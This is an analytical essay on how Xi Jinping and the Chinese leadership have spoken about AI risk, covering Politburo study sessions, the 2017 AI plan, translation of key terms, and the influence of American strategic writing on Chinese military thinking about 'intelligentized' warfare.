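# Xi Jinping, the Chinese leadership and AI risk: what leaders have said, who influenced them and what followed

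## Who makes Chinese AI policy and how leaders' statements are read

The Chinese leadership has called artificial intelligence a priority since 2017, when the government published a national plan for it. Since then, Chinese leaders have spoken mostly about growth, chips and industry, and less about danger. In April 2025 Xi Jinping, who heads the Communist Party, the state and the armed forces, spoke of "unprecedented" risks from AI. Other governments have an interest in knowing whether he meant it, because China might accept limits on the most capable systems if he did, and they could make concessions and get little in return if he did not.

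People outside the leadership can only infer what Xi believes from official texts, some knowledge of who writes and hears them, and the record of what the bureaucracy did next.

### The institutions

The party sets policy, at least on large questions, and the government carries it out. Xi has been General Secretary, the party's top post, since 2012, and observers expect him to keep it at the leadership reshuffle of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi opens Communist Party plenum, aims for firm governance measures*. He formally answers to the Central Committee, the party's large assembly of senior officials. Xinhua's *CPC plenum concludes, adopting resolution on persevering with full, rigorous Party self-governance* (2026) reports that the committee "fully affirmed" the leadership's work after Xi reported on it, which suggests that its oversight is light.

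The Politburo is the party's executive, with 22 members as of October 2026. A Standing Committee within it handles the most important business and rarely publishes its agendas. The Center for Strategic Translation, which translates party texts into English, describes the Politburo as a bridge between the Standing Committee and the rest of the party. The Politburo generally meets monthly, and Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026) describes these meetings as where the party line on a priority becomes clear before officials pass it down.

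Central commissions are party bodies that coordinate several ministries on one field, such as cyberspace or science and technology. Xi chairs many of them and created several. The State Council, China's cabinet, drafts plans and runs the ministries, but it takes important drafts to the Politburo first. For example, the list of meetings on the party website 人民网, *二十届中央政治局会议*, shows the Politburo discussing the new five-year plan in February 2026, before the national legislature took it up.

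The bodies below these do the detailed work on AI. The Cyberspace Administration regulates the internet and also serves as the office of a party commission. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the industry and oversees technical standards, while the Ministry of Science and Technology funds research. The foreign ministry presents China's position to other governments and at the United Nations.

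The military answers to the party's Central Military Commission, which Xi also chairs, and not to the State Council. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *習近平：確保槍桿子永遠聽黨指揮 深入推進共軍反腐* that purges had removed five of the commission's seven members by the summer of 2026, leaving Xi and one vice-chairman.

### How a study session works

Xi rarely speaks about AI at length in public, so much of the evidence comes from Politburo study sessions, where an expert briefs the leadership on one subject.

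Preparation starts months ahead. Hart (2021), in *The CCP's Shifting Priorities*, writes that topics come either from Politburo members, who can propose one from their own field, or from the party's General Office, the commissions and other policy bodies. Hart thinks Xi probably gives the final approval, and Xi's control of the commissions also gives him influence over the submissions. Party staff then choose a lecturer and work through the text with them. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, cites a professor who needed more than three months to prepare a 2013 lecture, and mentions up to three dress rehearsals.

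The session lasts about two hours and usually takes place on the day of a regular Politburo meeting. According to Gore (2020), in *CCP Politburo Collective Study Sessions*, it consists of 80 minutes of lecture, 30 of discussion and 10 of closing remarks by the General Secretary. Xinhua, the state news agency, then publishes a summary, which China-watchers call the readout.

The lecture took two thirds of the meeting, but the readout covers it in one sentence that names the lecturer. It covers the discussion with a stock line saying that the comrades listened carefully and held a discussion. Almost all of the rest summarizes Xi's ten minutes of remarks.

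So a readout is good evidence only of the message that Xi and his staff wanted officials to hear. Officials do pay attention to it. Hart gives the example of Xi's remarks on blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies, at a session in October 2019. In June 2021 the industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration cited that speech in their policy guidance. The message also reaches low-level institutions. After the Politburo studied natural disasters in April 2026, a college's architecture school put Xi's remarks at the top of its staff's political reading for May (建筑学院, 2026). Because the drafters stick so closely to stock language, a new phrase or the disappearance of an old one usually deserves attention.

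The readout of a study session is poor evidence for most of what a foreign reader wants to know. There is no transcript, so readers can't tell what the lecturer warned about, who objected, or whether Xi wrote the sentence about risk or just let it stand. Leaders also don't normally make their decisions at a session. ChinaTalk's contributor argues that sessions mostly settle and publicise a view the leader already holds, though action sometimes follows, as when a July 2023 session on military governance preceded a purge of generals. Gore is more critical and sees the sessions shifting from learning to signalling.

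The leadership also chooses what to publish. Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Politburo Hits the Books*, an analysis from the time of Xi's predecessor Hu Jintao, found no study sessions on Taiwan, corruption or popular protest, all subjects the leaders plainly cared about. Official accounts of ordinary Politburo meetings are selective too. The account of the 23 October 2026 meeting, *中共中央政治局召开会议* (2026) by 新华社 (Xinhua), ends by noting that the meeting also studied other matters, which it does not name. A readout that doesn't mention AI is therefore only weak evidence that the leaders are indifferent to it.

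### Counting the sessions

The number of sessions on a subject roughly indicates how much attention it gets. Hart counted 74 sessions under Xi up to July 2021, including 31 held by the Politburo that took office in 2017. That Politburo had held its 40th by July 2022, when *组织生活学习资料汇编* (2022), a collection of study texts from the university 重庆工商大学, included that session. The current Politburo held its 27th on 30 July 2026, according to the translation library of CSIS, a Washington think tank. This brings the total under Xi to at least 110.

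Two of the sessions, or under 2 per cent, had AI as their announced subject, in October 2018 and April 2025. By comparison, Hart put 17 of the first 74 under party affairs and nine under security and the military. ChinaTalk's contributor points out that each AI session came roughly two and a half years after a foreign shock. The first followed the program AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol, and the second followed the launch of ChatGPT. If the timing is more than coincidence, the sessions respond slowly and probably would not reflect the events of a single year.

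Technology as a whole accounts for roughly a quarter of the current Politburo's study sessions, up from around 15 per cent between 2018 and 2023, according to *Politburo gets marching orders for building "future industries"* (2026) by the consultancy Trivium China. Much of the apparent increase depends on how one session is classified. The official list, 人民网's *二十届中央政治局集体学习*, contained 23 sessions when Trivium wrote. Four of them, or 17 per cent, have titles that are clearly about science or technology (basic research, new energy technology, AI and, in January 2026, "future industries"). Adding a session on the governance of online life brings the share to 22 per cent.

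The numbering also has gaps, with no 13th session in the official list and no 26th in the CSIS list. The Politburo may have held these sessions without publicizing them, but neither list includes an explanation, and a count of published topics cannot show whether it did.

### Three terms that translators must decide

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, in the sense of freedom from accidents, and security, in the sense of protection from enemies or disorder, so English translators have to choose between them. In the readout of April 2025, Xi told officials to "ensure the safety, reliability, and controllability of AI", as translated in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. That translation is sound, but "ensure that AI is secure, reliable and under control" would be equally faithful.

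A Western AI researcher will probably read the CSET version to mean that models should not fail or behave in ways their makers did not intend. The alternative translation suggests concern about hackers, foreign suppliers and subversive content. Xi may have meant both, and a Chinese official would not have needed to ask. A sentence from the April 2026 disaster session uses the word twice, and English needs "high-level security" for the national goal and "safety" for people's lives and property. Counts of how often Xi mentions "AI safety" in English therefore depend partly on translators' choices.

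"Controllable" (*kekong*, 可控) is similarly hard to interpret. The April 2025 readout uses the word in two senses. Xi wanted an "autonomously controllable" base of AI chips and software, meaning one that foreign governments cannot cut off. He also wanted AI itself to be controllable, which can mean that a human operator can stop a system, that the system is protected against intrusion, or that the party can govern the content it produces. Readers can tell which of these is meant only from the surrounding text, which is often unclear.

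"Development and security" is the party's formula for pursuing growth and preventing danger together. Xi put it bluntly at a session on public order in February 2025, saying that development is a hard truth and security is a hard truth too, according to 新华社's *习近平主持二十届中共中央政治局第十九次集体学习并发表重要讲话*. The first half is a famous slogan of Deng Xiaoping, who opened China's economy to the market, so adding the second half amounts to correcting him. Officials attach the formula to nearly everything. In the account of the October 2026 meeting, it is an instruction to ministries after a round of party inspections. Readers therefore learn almost nothing from its presence in a text about AI, and they learn more by checking which half comes with a budget, a deadline or a responsible agency.

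### Does Xi decide, or do others write what he endorses?

How much weight Xi's vocabulary deserves depends on where policy comes from. The most influential account is *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), by Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. First, a problem appears in the real world. Xi's priorities and party ideology determine how officials perceive it. Scholars, think-tank analysts, journalists and company researchers then argue over what to do, in a layer Sheehan calls the "world of ideas". Finally, party and state agencies compete to write the rule.

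The argument relies largely on two cases. The news app Toutiao let an algorithm choose what people read, which threatened the party's ability to set a single narrative, according to the later Carnegie Endowment study (2024). Face-swapping videos caught the Chinese public's attention and made regulators consider the threat of deepfakes. Between 2017 and 2020 these worries moved through the bureaucracy without Xi needing to have a view on deepfakes. Regulators took stopgap measures on particular applications and asked analysts and technical bodies to study broader ones.

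Sheehan responds to the opposing view that Xi and the party can disregard their own rules unchecked, so the rules hardly matter. A milder version of this view is that the rules matter but Xi's preferences decide what goes into them. There is decent evidence for the milder version. Hart shows how far Xi controls the bodies that feed the Politburo's agenda, and the blockchain guidance cited a speech that Xi had given 20 months earlier. The choice of lecturers also supports it. Gore found more officials and fewer scholars among them under Xi, and the official list supports this finding for the current Politburo. Of the 20 outside lecturers up to April 2026, seven or eight came from universities, depending on how one classifies the director of a state laboratory. The rest came from party departments, the military, ministries' institutes and state academies.

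AI looks like a partial exception, since professors gave both lectures. Researchers can also reach leaders in other ways. At a symposium on basic research in April 2026, Xi heard from the science minister and several scientists, including Qiao Yu of Pujiang Laboratory, an AI research institute in Shanghai, according to 厦门大学嘉庚学院's *理论学习资料汇编* (2026).

Scientists' public remarks also need careful reading. The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that experts avoid contradicting a settled party line but have considerable freedom to speak when the leadership has not yet formed one. Most of the remarks it collects were made in Chinese for Chinese audiences, so they are unlikely to have been a show for foreigners. They could still reflect private interests. For example, Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua University professor who has warned about unreliable AI for years, is also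 chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Xi can put a subject on the agenda and stop almost anything, but he cannot draft technical rules and depends on others to propose options. It is still disputed whether his own worry, or lack of it, would change the outcome. Dates can help show who influenced whom. If a phrase about risk circulated among scholars and ministries before Xi used it, he was probably endorsing their work. They were probably following him if it spread only afterwards.

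### Three readings of the risk language

One reading is that Chinese leaders are worried about catastrophic risks from AI, such as mass-casualty weapons built with its help or AI systems beyond human control. The best evidence for this would be action that sacrifices other goals, such as testing requirements that delay Chinese companies' models or spending on safety research that could have gone to chips. Specific descriptions of the danger in documents for domestic officials would also support it. The lecturers' own interest in risk is weak evidence. Gao Wen, who gave the 2018 lecture, later co-wrote a paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks. But party staff pick lecturers who fit the leader's priorities, so his selection shows that such views were acceptable, but not that they persuaded anyone.

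On another reading, the warnings serve diplomatic or political ends. They make China look responsible compared with the United States, win support in poorer countries and justify control over information at home. If this is right, the warnings should cluster around summits and be stronger in texts for foreigners than in texts for Chinese officials. They should also appear alongside goals Beijing had anyway, such as more influence over international standards.

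The remaining reading is that leaders' words matter less than bureaucratic and economic interests. On this view, ministries want jurisdiction, companies want sales and local governments want growth, and policy follows from those interests whatever Xi says about danger. Evidence for this would be strong statements followed by no action, or by rules that the responsible ministry had already been preparing. ChinaTalk's contributor gave an early example in the spring of 2025, writing that the party's call for an AI safety oversight system, made in its July 2024 reform decision, had "yet to bear any substantive fruit".

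That nine-month silence also shows how hard it is to tell the readings apart. It fits leaders who never meant what they said and a bureaucracy that did not care, but worried leaders with a slow administration would have produced the same delay. More than one reading can also be true, of different people or of the same person at different times. Evidence that fits all the readings, including most speeches, should not change anyone's view much.

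### Four grades of commitment

The value of a statement to another government also depends on what it binds anyone to do. Four grades cover the range:

- A *general statement* expresses a value or an aim. "Ensure the safety, reliability, and controllability of AI" is one. No later event could show that China had broken it.
- A *political pledge* names something that a leader or government will do or refrain from doing. Observers can sometimes tell whether it happened, but no court or inspector stands behind it, and the cost of breaking it is embarrassment.
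- A *domestic rule* has legal or administrative force inside China. It names who must comply and which agency enforces it, though the party can change it without asking any other country.
- A *verified agreement* binds China and at least one other state, and gives each some means of checking the other. Nuclear arms treaties with on-site inspections are the usual model.

The grade describes the form of a commitment, and a formal commitment may not be followed in practice. A pledge Xi has made in person may restrain companies more than an unenforced rule, because officials risk more by embarrassing Xi than by overlooking a regulation.

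## The 2017 AI plan and the 2018 Politburo session

Xi became personally involved in AI policy in stages. In 2016, AI was a project for the science ministry and the engineering academy. The State Council turned it into a national plan in July 2017, and Xi at first left oversight of the plan to Liu Yandong, the Politburo member responsible for science. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* describes her as having little technical background and relying on the science agencies for the details. In October 2018, Xi himself chaired a Politburo session on AI.

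### AlphaGo and the "Sputnik moment"

The usual explanation for the 2017 AI plan begins with Go, an ancient Chinese board game at which experts had expected people to keep beating computers for years. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's best player, in China, and the authorities stopped Chinese websites from broadcasting the match. Many writers have since called these defeats China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that frightened the United States into spending much more on science.

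The claim rests on less evidence than its popularity suggests. The news site Quartz and a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS (2017) both took it from one New York Times article, which relied on two unnamed professors. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), an early Oxford study of Chinese AI policy, cites the same article and adds that the professors had advised on the 2017 plan. They were therefore in a position to know, but they were also explaining their own work to a foreign newspaper, and alarm about a foreign machine can help researchers win funding. Kai-Fu Lee, who applied the phrase to the Ke Jie match in his book *AI Superpowers*, also had a financial interest as a leading investor in Chinese AI companies.

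Work on the plan began well before the Ke Jie match, so the match cannot have caused it. On 1 September 2016, almost nine months before Ke played, the Chinese Academy of Engineering convened experts to draft an AI strategy for the period to 2030. The science ministry had commissioned the work, according to Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016), a notice about one of the experts. The notice also says that "the governor of China" approved the idea, presumably a rough translation of a phrase for the national leadership. In February 2017 the government added AI to its list of science "megaprojects", a status that brings substantial funding. MIT Technology Review's *China’s Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country’s AI Future*, which covered the Go summit at which Ke lost, described this as already decided. The State Council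 finished its plan six weeks after the summit.

The Lee Sedol match fits better, since it took place about half a year before the academy's meeting. The Chinese military noticed it. CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) quotes a publication by the joint operations command centre of the Central Military Commission, from several months after the match, on the "enormous potential" of AI in combat command. That is better evidence than the professors' recollections, because officers wrote it at the time and for each other. But AI was not among the 15 entries when the government published its first list of megaprojects in July 2016, four months after Lee lost, so the government reacted more slowly than the United States did to Sputnik.

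Officials had also begun this work before either match. Ding traces important parts of the plan to earlier science programmes and links it to "Internet Plus", a digital-economy initiative of 2015. Three ministries published a robotics plan in April 2016, too soon after the first match to have been written in response. AlphaGo probably expanded and sped up work that was already under way, as did American government reports on AI, which Chinese officials read closely. None of this evidence concerns Xi personally, and there is no public record that he watched the games or drew any lesson from them.

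### The plan of July 2017

The State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The English text is in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by a project that translates Chinese technology policy. The drafters called AI a "strategic technology" and a new focus of international competition. They were frank about China's weaknesses, among them basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. The plan sets targets for three dates:

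| | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's position | In step with the most advanced countries | Major breakthroughs in basic theory, with some technologies leading the world | The world's primary centre of AI innovation |
| Core AI industry | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| Related industries | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |
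| Rules | First ethical norms, policies and regulations, in some areas | First laws and regulations, and a capacity to assess and control AI security | More comprehensive laws, norms and policies |

Ding compared the plan's 2020 target for the core AI industry with a market-research estimate for 2017 and found that the industry would have to grow tenfold in three years.

The plan sets deadlines for both growth and rules, but a numerical target only for growth. The core industry was to pass 400 billion yuan by 2025, which could be checked. China was also to form a "capacity to assess and control" the security of AI by then, but whether it had done so would be a matter of opinion, and the passage on supervision names no agency accountable for it.

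The opening survey of the 2017 plan includes a short paragraph on risk, after those on international competition, the economy and public services. It predicts that AI will change employment, unsettle law and social theory, violate privacy and challenge international norms. It also expects effects on government, economic security and social stability. It therefore calls on officials to attend to "potential safety risks" while "vigorously developing AI". The preceding paragraph presents AI as a tool for maintaining social stability, and describes its ability to detect shifts in the public's thinking early as irreplaceable.

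The legal and ethical programme, near the end of the plan, is fairly detailed for an industrial plan. It covers civil and criminal liability, privacy, tracing responsibility when something goes wrong, a code of conduct for designers, test methods, security certification and punishment for the abuse of data. The government would supervise both the design and use of systems. Much of this was meant to help companies sell products. For instance, new safety rules for driverless cars and service robots were to "lay a legal foundation for the rapid application of new technology". The plan ranks jobs as the main concern in the near term and social ethics as the main concern in the long term.

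One exception to this pattern is "robot alienation", which the drafters listed among the problems that China should study with other countries. In Marxist vocabulary, alienation happens when something people have made becomes a power over them, so the phrase probably refers to machines that act against their makers' purposes. It is the closest the plan comes to mentioning loss of control (*shikong*, 失控), meaning AI systems that act outside human control. The drafters did not explain the phrase or assign anyone to work on the problem.

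Chinese leaders could have said more about AI risk, because people in China were already discussing it. A 2017 book by the research institute of Tencent, one of the country's largest internet companies, discussed the Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines that Western researchers had drawn up that January and that include warnings about very capable systems. Ding reports that the book called for "strong regulations" and for "controlling spells" on AI, while other leading figures in Chinese AI dismissed such talk. At that point, company researchers and academics were having this debate, and the leadership had taken up little of it.

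### The books behind Xi's desk

In his address to the party's five-yearly congress in October 2017, Xi asked for closer integration of the internet, big data and AI with the real economy, as China Daily's *Understanding China* (2018) recounts. The remark was about new sources of growth.

Ten weeks later he gave his televised New Year address for 2018 from his office, and Chinese internet users examined the bookshelves behind him, as they do every January. According to Quartz, they found two popular books on AI there for the first time. *The Master Algorithm* by Pedro Domingos is about machine learning and how it is changing business, politics, science and war. In *Augmented*, Brett King argues that new technologies will change the world more in the next 20 years than it has changed in the past 250. The shelves also held *The Communist Manifesto*, *Das Kapital*, the *Odyssey* and *The Old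 Man and the Sea*.

State media confirmed both titles within weeks, so the sighting is reliable. China Daily's *Xi's bookshelf illustrates goal of developing AI powerhouse* (2018) mentions that a social media account run by the overseas edition of People's Daily, the party's newspaper, had sorted Xi's books into eight categories and filed these two under new scientific works. Party media were thus drawing public attention to the shelf, and China Daily used its headline to present it as a sign that China aimed to become an AI powerhouse.

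A book on display proves that somebody in Xi's office was content for the country to see it, and probably that somebody chose it, but not that Xi read it. Joshi (2018), in *The reading list of Xi Jinping*, warned that speculation about the books rests on the assumption that Xi has read them or means to, though he also thought the choice of titles meaningful. Even if Xi read both, they are weak evidence that he was concerned about danger, since both are mainly about how much the technology will change. His interest in AI also began earlier. The plan was five months old by then, and he had already spoken about AI at the congress.

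### The session of 31 October 2018

The Politburo devoted its ninth study session of the term to the state of AI and where it was heading. The lecturer, the Peking University professor Gao Wen, was already advising the government on carrying out the 2017 plan as a member of a committee it had set up earlier in 2018, according to the editors' note in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). The committee's head, Pan Yunhe, was a former executive vice-president of the engineering academy that had worked on the strategy in 2016, according to a ministry list translated by CSET (2018).

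Xi described AI as a "strategic technology" with a "lead goose" effect, meaning that other industries would follow it. He called faster AI development an important "strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global competition. He said China should be in the front rank in AI theory and that its core technologies should be "firmly grasped in our own hands". He wanted AI used in manufacturing, schools, hospitals, elderly care, city management and policing.

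Writers at the time took the session to be about growth and self-reliance. The title of Cao (2018), *Advance AI to spur economy, Xi urges*, is a fair summary of the state's English-language version. Bishop (2018), in *Politburo signals more support for economy*, an issue of the newsletter Sinocism from the same day, emphasised the race for core technology and noted that the Politburo had admitted in a separate meeting that day that the economy was deteriorating. CNAS later found that Xi had repeated the main conclusions of the 2017 plan and of Made in China 2025, the 2015 industrial programme, on world leadership and dependence on foreign suppliers.

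That dependence had nearly bankrupted ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, after the United States banned American companies from supplying it in the spring of 2018. In a lecture that autumn, quoted by CNAS, the computer scientist Tan Tieniu told senior legislators that China must learn from the ban and avoid a repeat of the "disaster". The ban seems a better explanation for the 2018 session's emphasis on core technology than AlphaGo, which ChinaTalk's contributor linked to the session. The ban came only six months before the session, while AlphaGo's win was two and a half years old.

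The passage on risk comes near the end, in a paragraph about public services and social control, shortly after the call for more AI in policing. Xi told officials to "strengthen the analysis and prevention of potential risks in the development of AI", protect the people's interests and national security, and keep AI "secure, reliable, and controllable". In a second sentence, he called for research on legal, ethical and social questions and for laws and ethical principles to match. In DigiChina's English version, the two sentences are about 75 of some 1,200 words, or 6 per cent.

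Xi named no specific risk, but whoever drafted his remarks plainly worked from the 2017 plan, so it is the best guide to what he had in mind. The plan uses the same three adjectives, though DigiChina translated the first, *anquan*, as "safe" in 2017 and "secure" a year later. It also calls, in the same words, for research on "legal, ethical, and social issues", and for breakthroughs in AI's theories, methods, tools and systems. Going by the dates, Xi was endorsing language that the bureaucracy had written at least 15 months earlier, and the "potential risks" were most likely those in the plan: lost jobs, violated privacy, unclear liability, leaked secrets, weak cybersecurity and social unrest.

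Apart from the word "controllable", nothing in the readout suggests that Xi was already worried about catastrophe, and the word has a more ordinary meaning in the plan. It is broad enough to cover the risk of machines escaping human control, though, and Gao may have talked about that risk.

Once Xi had used the language, officials could cite him for it, as they later did with his remarks on blockchain. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* pointed out that he used the same three adjectives again in April 2025.

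### What foreigners heard and what officials heard

Chinese statements for foreign audiences in 2018 were more specific about the dangers of AI, and sometimes much stronger. In July Fu Ying, a senior legislator and former diplomat, told an international conference that Chinese technologists and policymakers agreed about the "threat" of AI "to mankind". She proposed that countries work together to prevent it, according to CNAS. The readout that Chinese officials received three months later contains no such language.

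The difference between the two audiences fits the view that Chinese warnings about AI served diplomacy. The support is modest because Fu was speaking at a forum on international security, where threats are the natural subject, while the Politburo session was about technology and industry.

A better test is Xi's speech to Chinese officials on preventing major risks. He gave it on 21 January 2019 to provincial and ministerial leaders at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. CSIS's *Improve Prevention and Control Capabilities, Focus on Preventing and Resolving Major Risks* has the official summary in Chinese and English. Xi warned of "black swans", which nobody sees coming, and "gray rhinos", which are obvious but ignored. He discussed risks in seven fields: politics, ideology, the economy, science and technology, society, the external environment and the party itself.

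Xi mentioned AI once, in the paragraph on science and technology. Most of that paragraph is about weaknesses in Chinese research, such as duplicated spending and scattered teams, so he apparently saw China falling behind as the main danger in this field. At the end he asked for an early-warning system for technological security and for faster legislation on AI, gene editing, medical diagnostics, autonomous driving, drones and service robots. (In the English translation this list goes with the early-warning system, but in the Chinese it goes with the legislation.) Xi probably included gene editing because a Chinese scientist had announced the birth of gene-edited babies two months before. The 2017 plan had already called for safety rules, with autonomous driving and service robots as its two examples.

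This statement is the best evidence up to then that Xi considered AI a source of danger. He made it in a speech about risk, to the people who would have to act, and he asked for laws, which observers could later check for. But he gave AI no more attention than drones or medical diagnostics, and he would probably have said more to that audience if he had feared an AI catastrophe.

The public record up to early 2019 makes it fairly clear that Xi and his colleagues wanted AI for growth, national power and control at home, and feared above all that foreigners could cut them off from it. They accepted that AI would cause problems and wanted rules to deal with them. The published summaries don't mention catastrophic risk, and the claim that Xi was concerned about it by 2018 rests on one ambiguous adjective, though the leaders may have discussed it without the summaries recording it.

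## American strategic writing on AI and its Chinese readers

By 2018 the Chinese officials who worked on AI were routinely reading American reports about it. The fullest first-hand account is *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, a 2019 CNAS report by Gregory Allen, an American defence analyst who visited China four times in the second half of 2018. Chinese military writing clearly drew on American ideas, but it is harder to establish whether those ideas changed any decision. The only visible route by which they reached Xi was through his own officers.

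### What Allen saw and what he inferred

Allen attended two security conferences in Beijing, the World Peace Forum in July and the Xiangshan Forum in October. He then went to an investors' conference in Hong Kong and on a fact-finding tour of Shenzhen. On these trips he met senior foreign ministry officials, heads of military AI research organisations, think-tank scholars and company executives. He promised some of them anonymity, so readers often can't tell how senior a speaker was.

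Allen's hosts knew American work on AI well. He writes that Chinese government bodies routinely translate, circulate and analyse reports by the American government and think tanks, and that official Chinese reports on AI often cite the think tanks. The only such text he names is a 2017 study he wrote with Taniel Chan. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, summarized it in a section of a white paper on AI security in September 2018. The summary is solid evidence that an American text reached a Chinese government institute, but it doesn't show whether anyone more senior read the study. Allen was also most likely to notice references to his own work.

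One think-tank scholar told Allen that the United States would probably spend too much on maintaining old weapons and too little on the new ones that would make them obsolete. China could then skip a stage, which Chinese planners call "leapfrog development". Allen does not trace this view to any particular text, but American defence writers often make the same complaint about the Pentagon, so the scholar may well have learned it from them.

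Two of Allen's 16 judgments name Xi. The first is that Xi believes leadership in AI is critical to military and economic power, and the second is that he wants China to lead the world in AI and depend less on foreign technology. Both are inferences, since Allen does not claim to have met Xi. Xi's published remarks at the 2018 Politburo session support the second well. For the first, Allen mostly quotes the State Council's 2017 plan, which other people drafted, and adds that the subject had received sustained attention from the top leadership. He warns that any generalization about the leadership is bound to oversimplify.

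Allen is more careful when he writes about AI's dangers, attributing worry about an arms race to "Chinese officials and government reports" without naming Xi. His report is therefore evidence that people below Xi were worried in 2018, but it doesn't show whether Xi was.

### The American texts

The earliest relevant American text is the Third Offset Strategy, which the Pentagon announced in November 2014. An "offset" makes up for an enemy's strength with better technology. The United States offset larger Soviet armies with nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and with precision weapons, sensors and stealth aircraft from the 1970s. By 2014 China and Russia were building their own precision weapons, and Pentagon officials looked to AI and robotics for the next advantage. According to *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017), an early study of AI in the Chinese military, they mostly had in mind people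 and machines working as a team, which they called the "centaur" model.

The Obama White House published three reports on AI in late 2016. The first surveyed AI's uses and the rules it might need, and concluded that the fear of machines far more intelligent than people should have little effect on current policy. The second laid out seven priorities for federal research, including AI's safety and security and its "ethical, legal, and societal implications". The third dealt with jobs.

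China's 2017 plan refers to "legal, ethical, and social issues", a phrase Xi later repeated. It may have come from the American research plan, which has a very similar phrase, but scientists had used nearly the same words about genetics since around 1990, so it could have come from many places.

Allen and Chan's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* appeared in July 2017, the same month as the Chinese plan. They compared AI with nuclear weapons, aircraft, cyber weapons and biotechnology, and argued that it could transform military power as much as any of these had. They proposed that American policy should aim to keep the technological lead, support peaceful uses and reduce catastrophic risk. CAICT's researchers therefore had a text that presented AI as both an advantage to pursue and a possible source of catastrophe.

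Ding collected most of the evidence that such texts mattered in Beijing. He writes that after the Pentagon's announcement, the Chinese military revised its modernization plans to invest more in AI. Chinese internet searches for "artificial intelligence" jumped when the first Obama report came out, though they rose more after AlphaGo's victory. In the 2017 Tencent book, scholars from Tencent and CAICT wrote that every American move in AI "necessarily affects the fate of all of humanity". Their chapter on China described the country as going from "running after" others to "setting the pace".

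There are two reasons to discount some of this. Work on the Chinese plan had already begun when the first Obama report came out, so the reports could have influenced its wording but not the decision to have a plan. The analysts also weren't independent of each other. Allen and Ding both thank Kania, and Ding's source for the similarity between the Chinese plan and the Obama reports is an article by Allen and Kania. Ding warns of "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming that a foreign government reacts to events as one's own would.

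### From "military revolution" to "intelligentized" warfare

The idea that AI will change war as much as earlier military revolutions did can be traced through the documents. Kania points out that Soviet theorists were the first to see what information technology could do on the battlefield, even though the Americans had better computers. American strategists developed the idea as the "revolution in military affairs", and the Chinese military adopted it. Chinese officers came to describe their modernization as a move from mechanized to "informatized" (*xinxihua*, 信息化) warfare, in which networks and data decide battles.

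China went through that change late and with difficulty. According to Kania, Chinese officers feared that AI would open another "generational gap" between them and the Americans, or even expose them to a "technological surprise attack". They followed the Third Offset closely. After AlphaGo's first victory, military scholars held a workshop on what the game meant for command. The joint command centre's article on the subject, which Allen quotes, appeared in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, in August 2016.

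The stage after informatized warfare is "intelligentized" (*zhinenghua*, 智能化) warfare. AI would be as important in it as information technology is in today's wars. Major General Wang Kebin, who had run the military's informatization department, presented it as the last step in a sequence that began with digital equipment and continued with networks. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who headed the Central Military Commission's science and technology body, warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!"

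China's defence white paper of July 2019, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, made the idea official for foreign readers by stating that war was evolving towards informatized warfare and that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The paper accused the United States of seeking absolute military superiority through innovation, and named technological surprise and a growing technological generation gap as risks to China's military security. Kania had found the same two fears in officers' writings two years earlier.

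By then the idea had become conventional. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) surveyed 52 articles on intelligentized warfare that party, government and military outlets had published between October 2017 and December 2020, and described the Chinese military as expecting AI and autonomous weapons to dominate the battlefield. Kania (2021) reported that Chinese military leaders saw the change from informatized to intelligentized war as already under way.

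#### Influence or parallel reasoning?

Chinese officers could have reached these conclusions on their own, since they saw the same technology and watched the same Go match. Kania found many borrowed American terms and programmes in Chinese writing, which are better evidence of influence than shared conclusions. Several Chinese articles analysed Deep Green, a Pentagon research programme of the mid-2000s that tried to predict the results of a commander's options during a battle. Chinese writers also regularly used the "OODA loop", an American colonel's model of how fighters observe, orient, decide and act.

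They also adopted the American distinction between a human "in the loop", who takes part in each decision, and a human "on the loop", who supervises. The distinction appears in a Chinese patent for a system that lets one person control several drones. Kania thinks the military took most of its concepts of human-machine cooperation from American writings and did not define them clearly.

The framework itself looks more home-grown. Chinese officers already divided modernization into stages, and "intelligentized" became the next one. They also disagreed with the Americans on important points. The Pentagon's official position was to keep people closely involved, but some Chinese writers expected a battlefield "singularity", the point when fighting becomes too fast for the human mind. Commanders would then keep final authority without taking part in each decision.

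Kania links this interest in automated command to senior Chinese commanders' distrust of their subordinates and their preference for controlling units directly. A machine that helps them do so would be attractive, but the same habits could also make them unwilling to trust it. As a civilian example of what might worry the party, she cites two chatbots that Tencent shut down in 2017 after they called the party corrupt and incompetent. To a party official this was AI out of control, although the chatbots put no one's life at risk.

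The evidence suggests that American writing gave the Chinese military much of its vocabulary for discussing AI, many of its proposed uses for AI and some of its urgency. The belief that AI would transform war probably didn't depend on American writing. Chinese officers already had a theory of military revolutions into which they could fit AlphaGo, and it would have impressed them even if the Pentagon had never announced an offset strategy.

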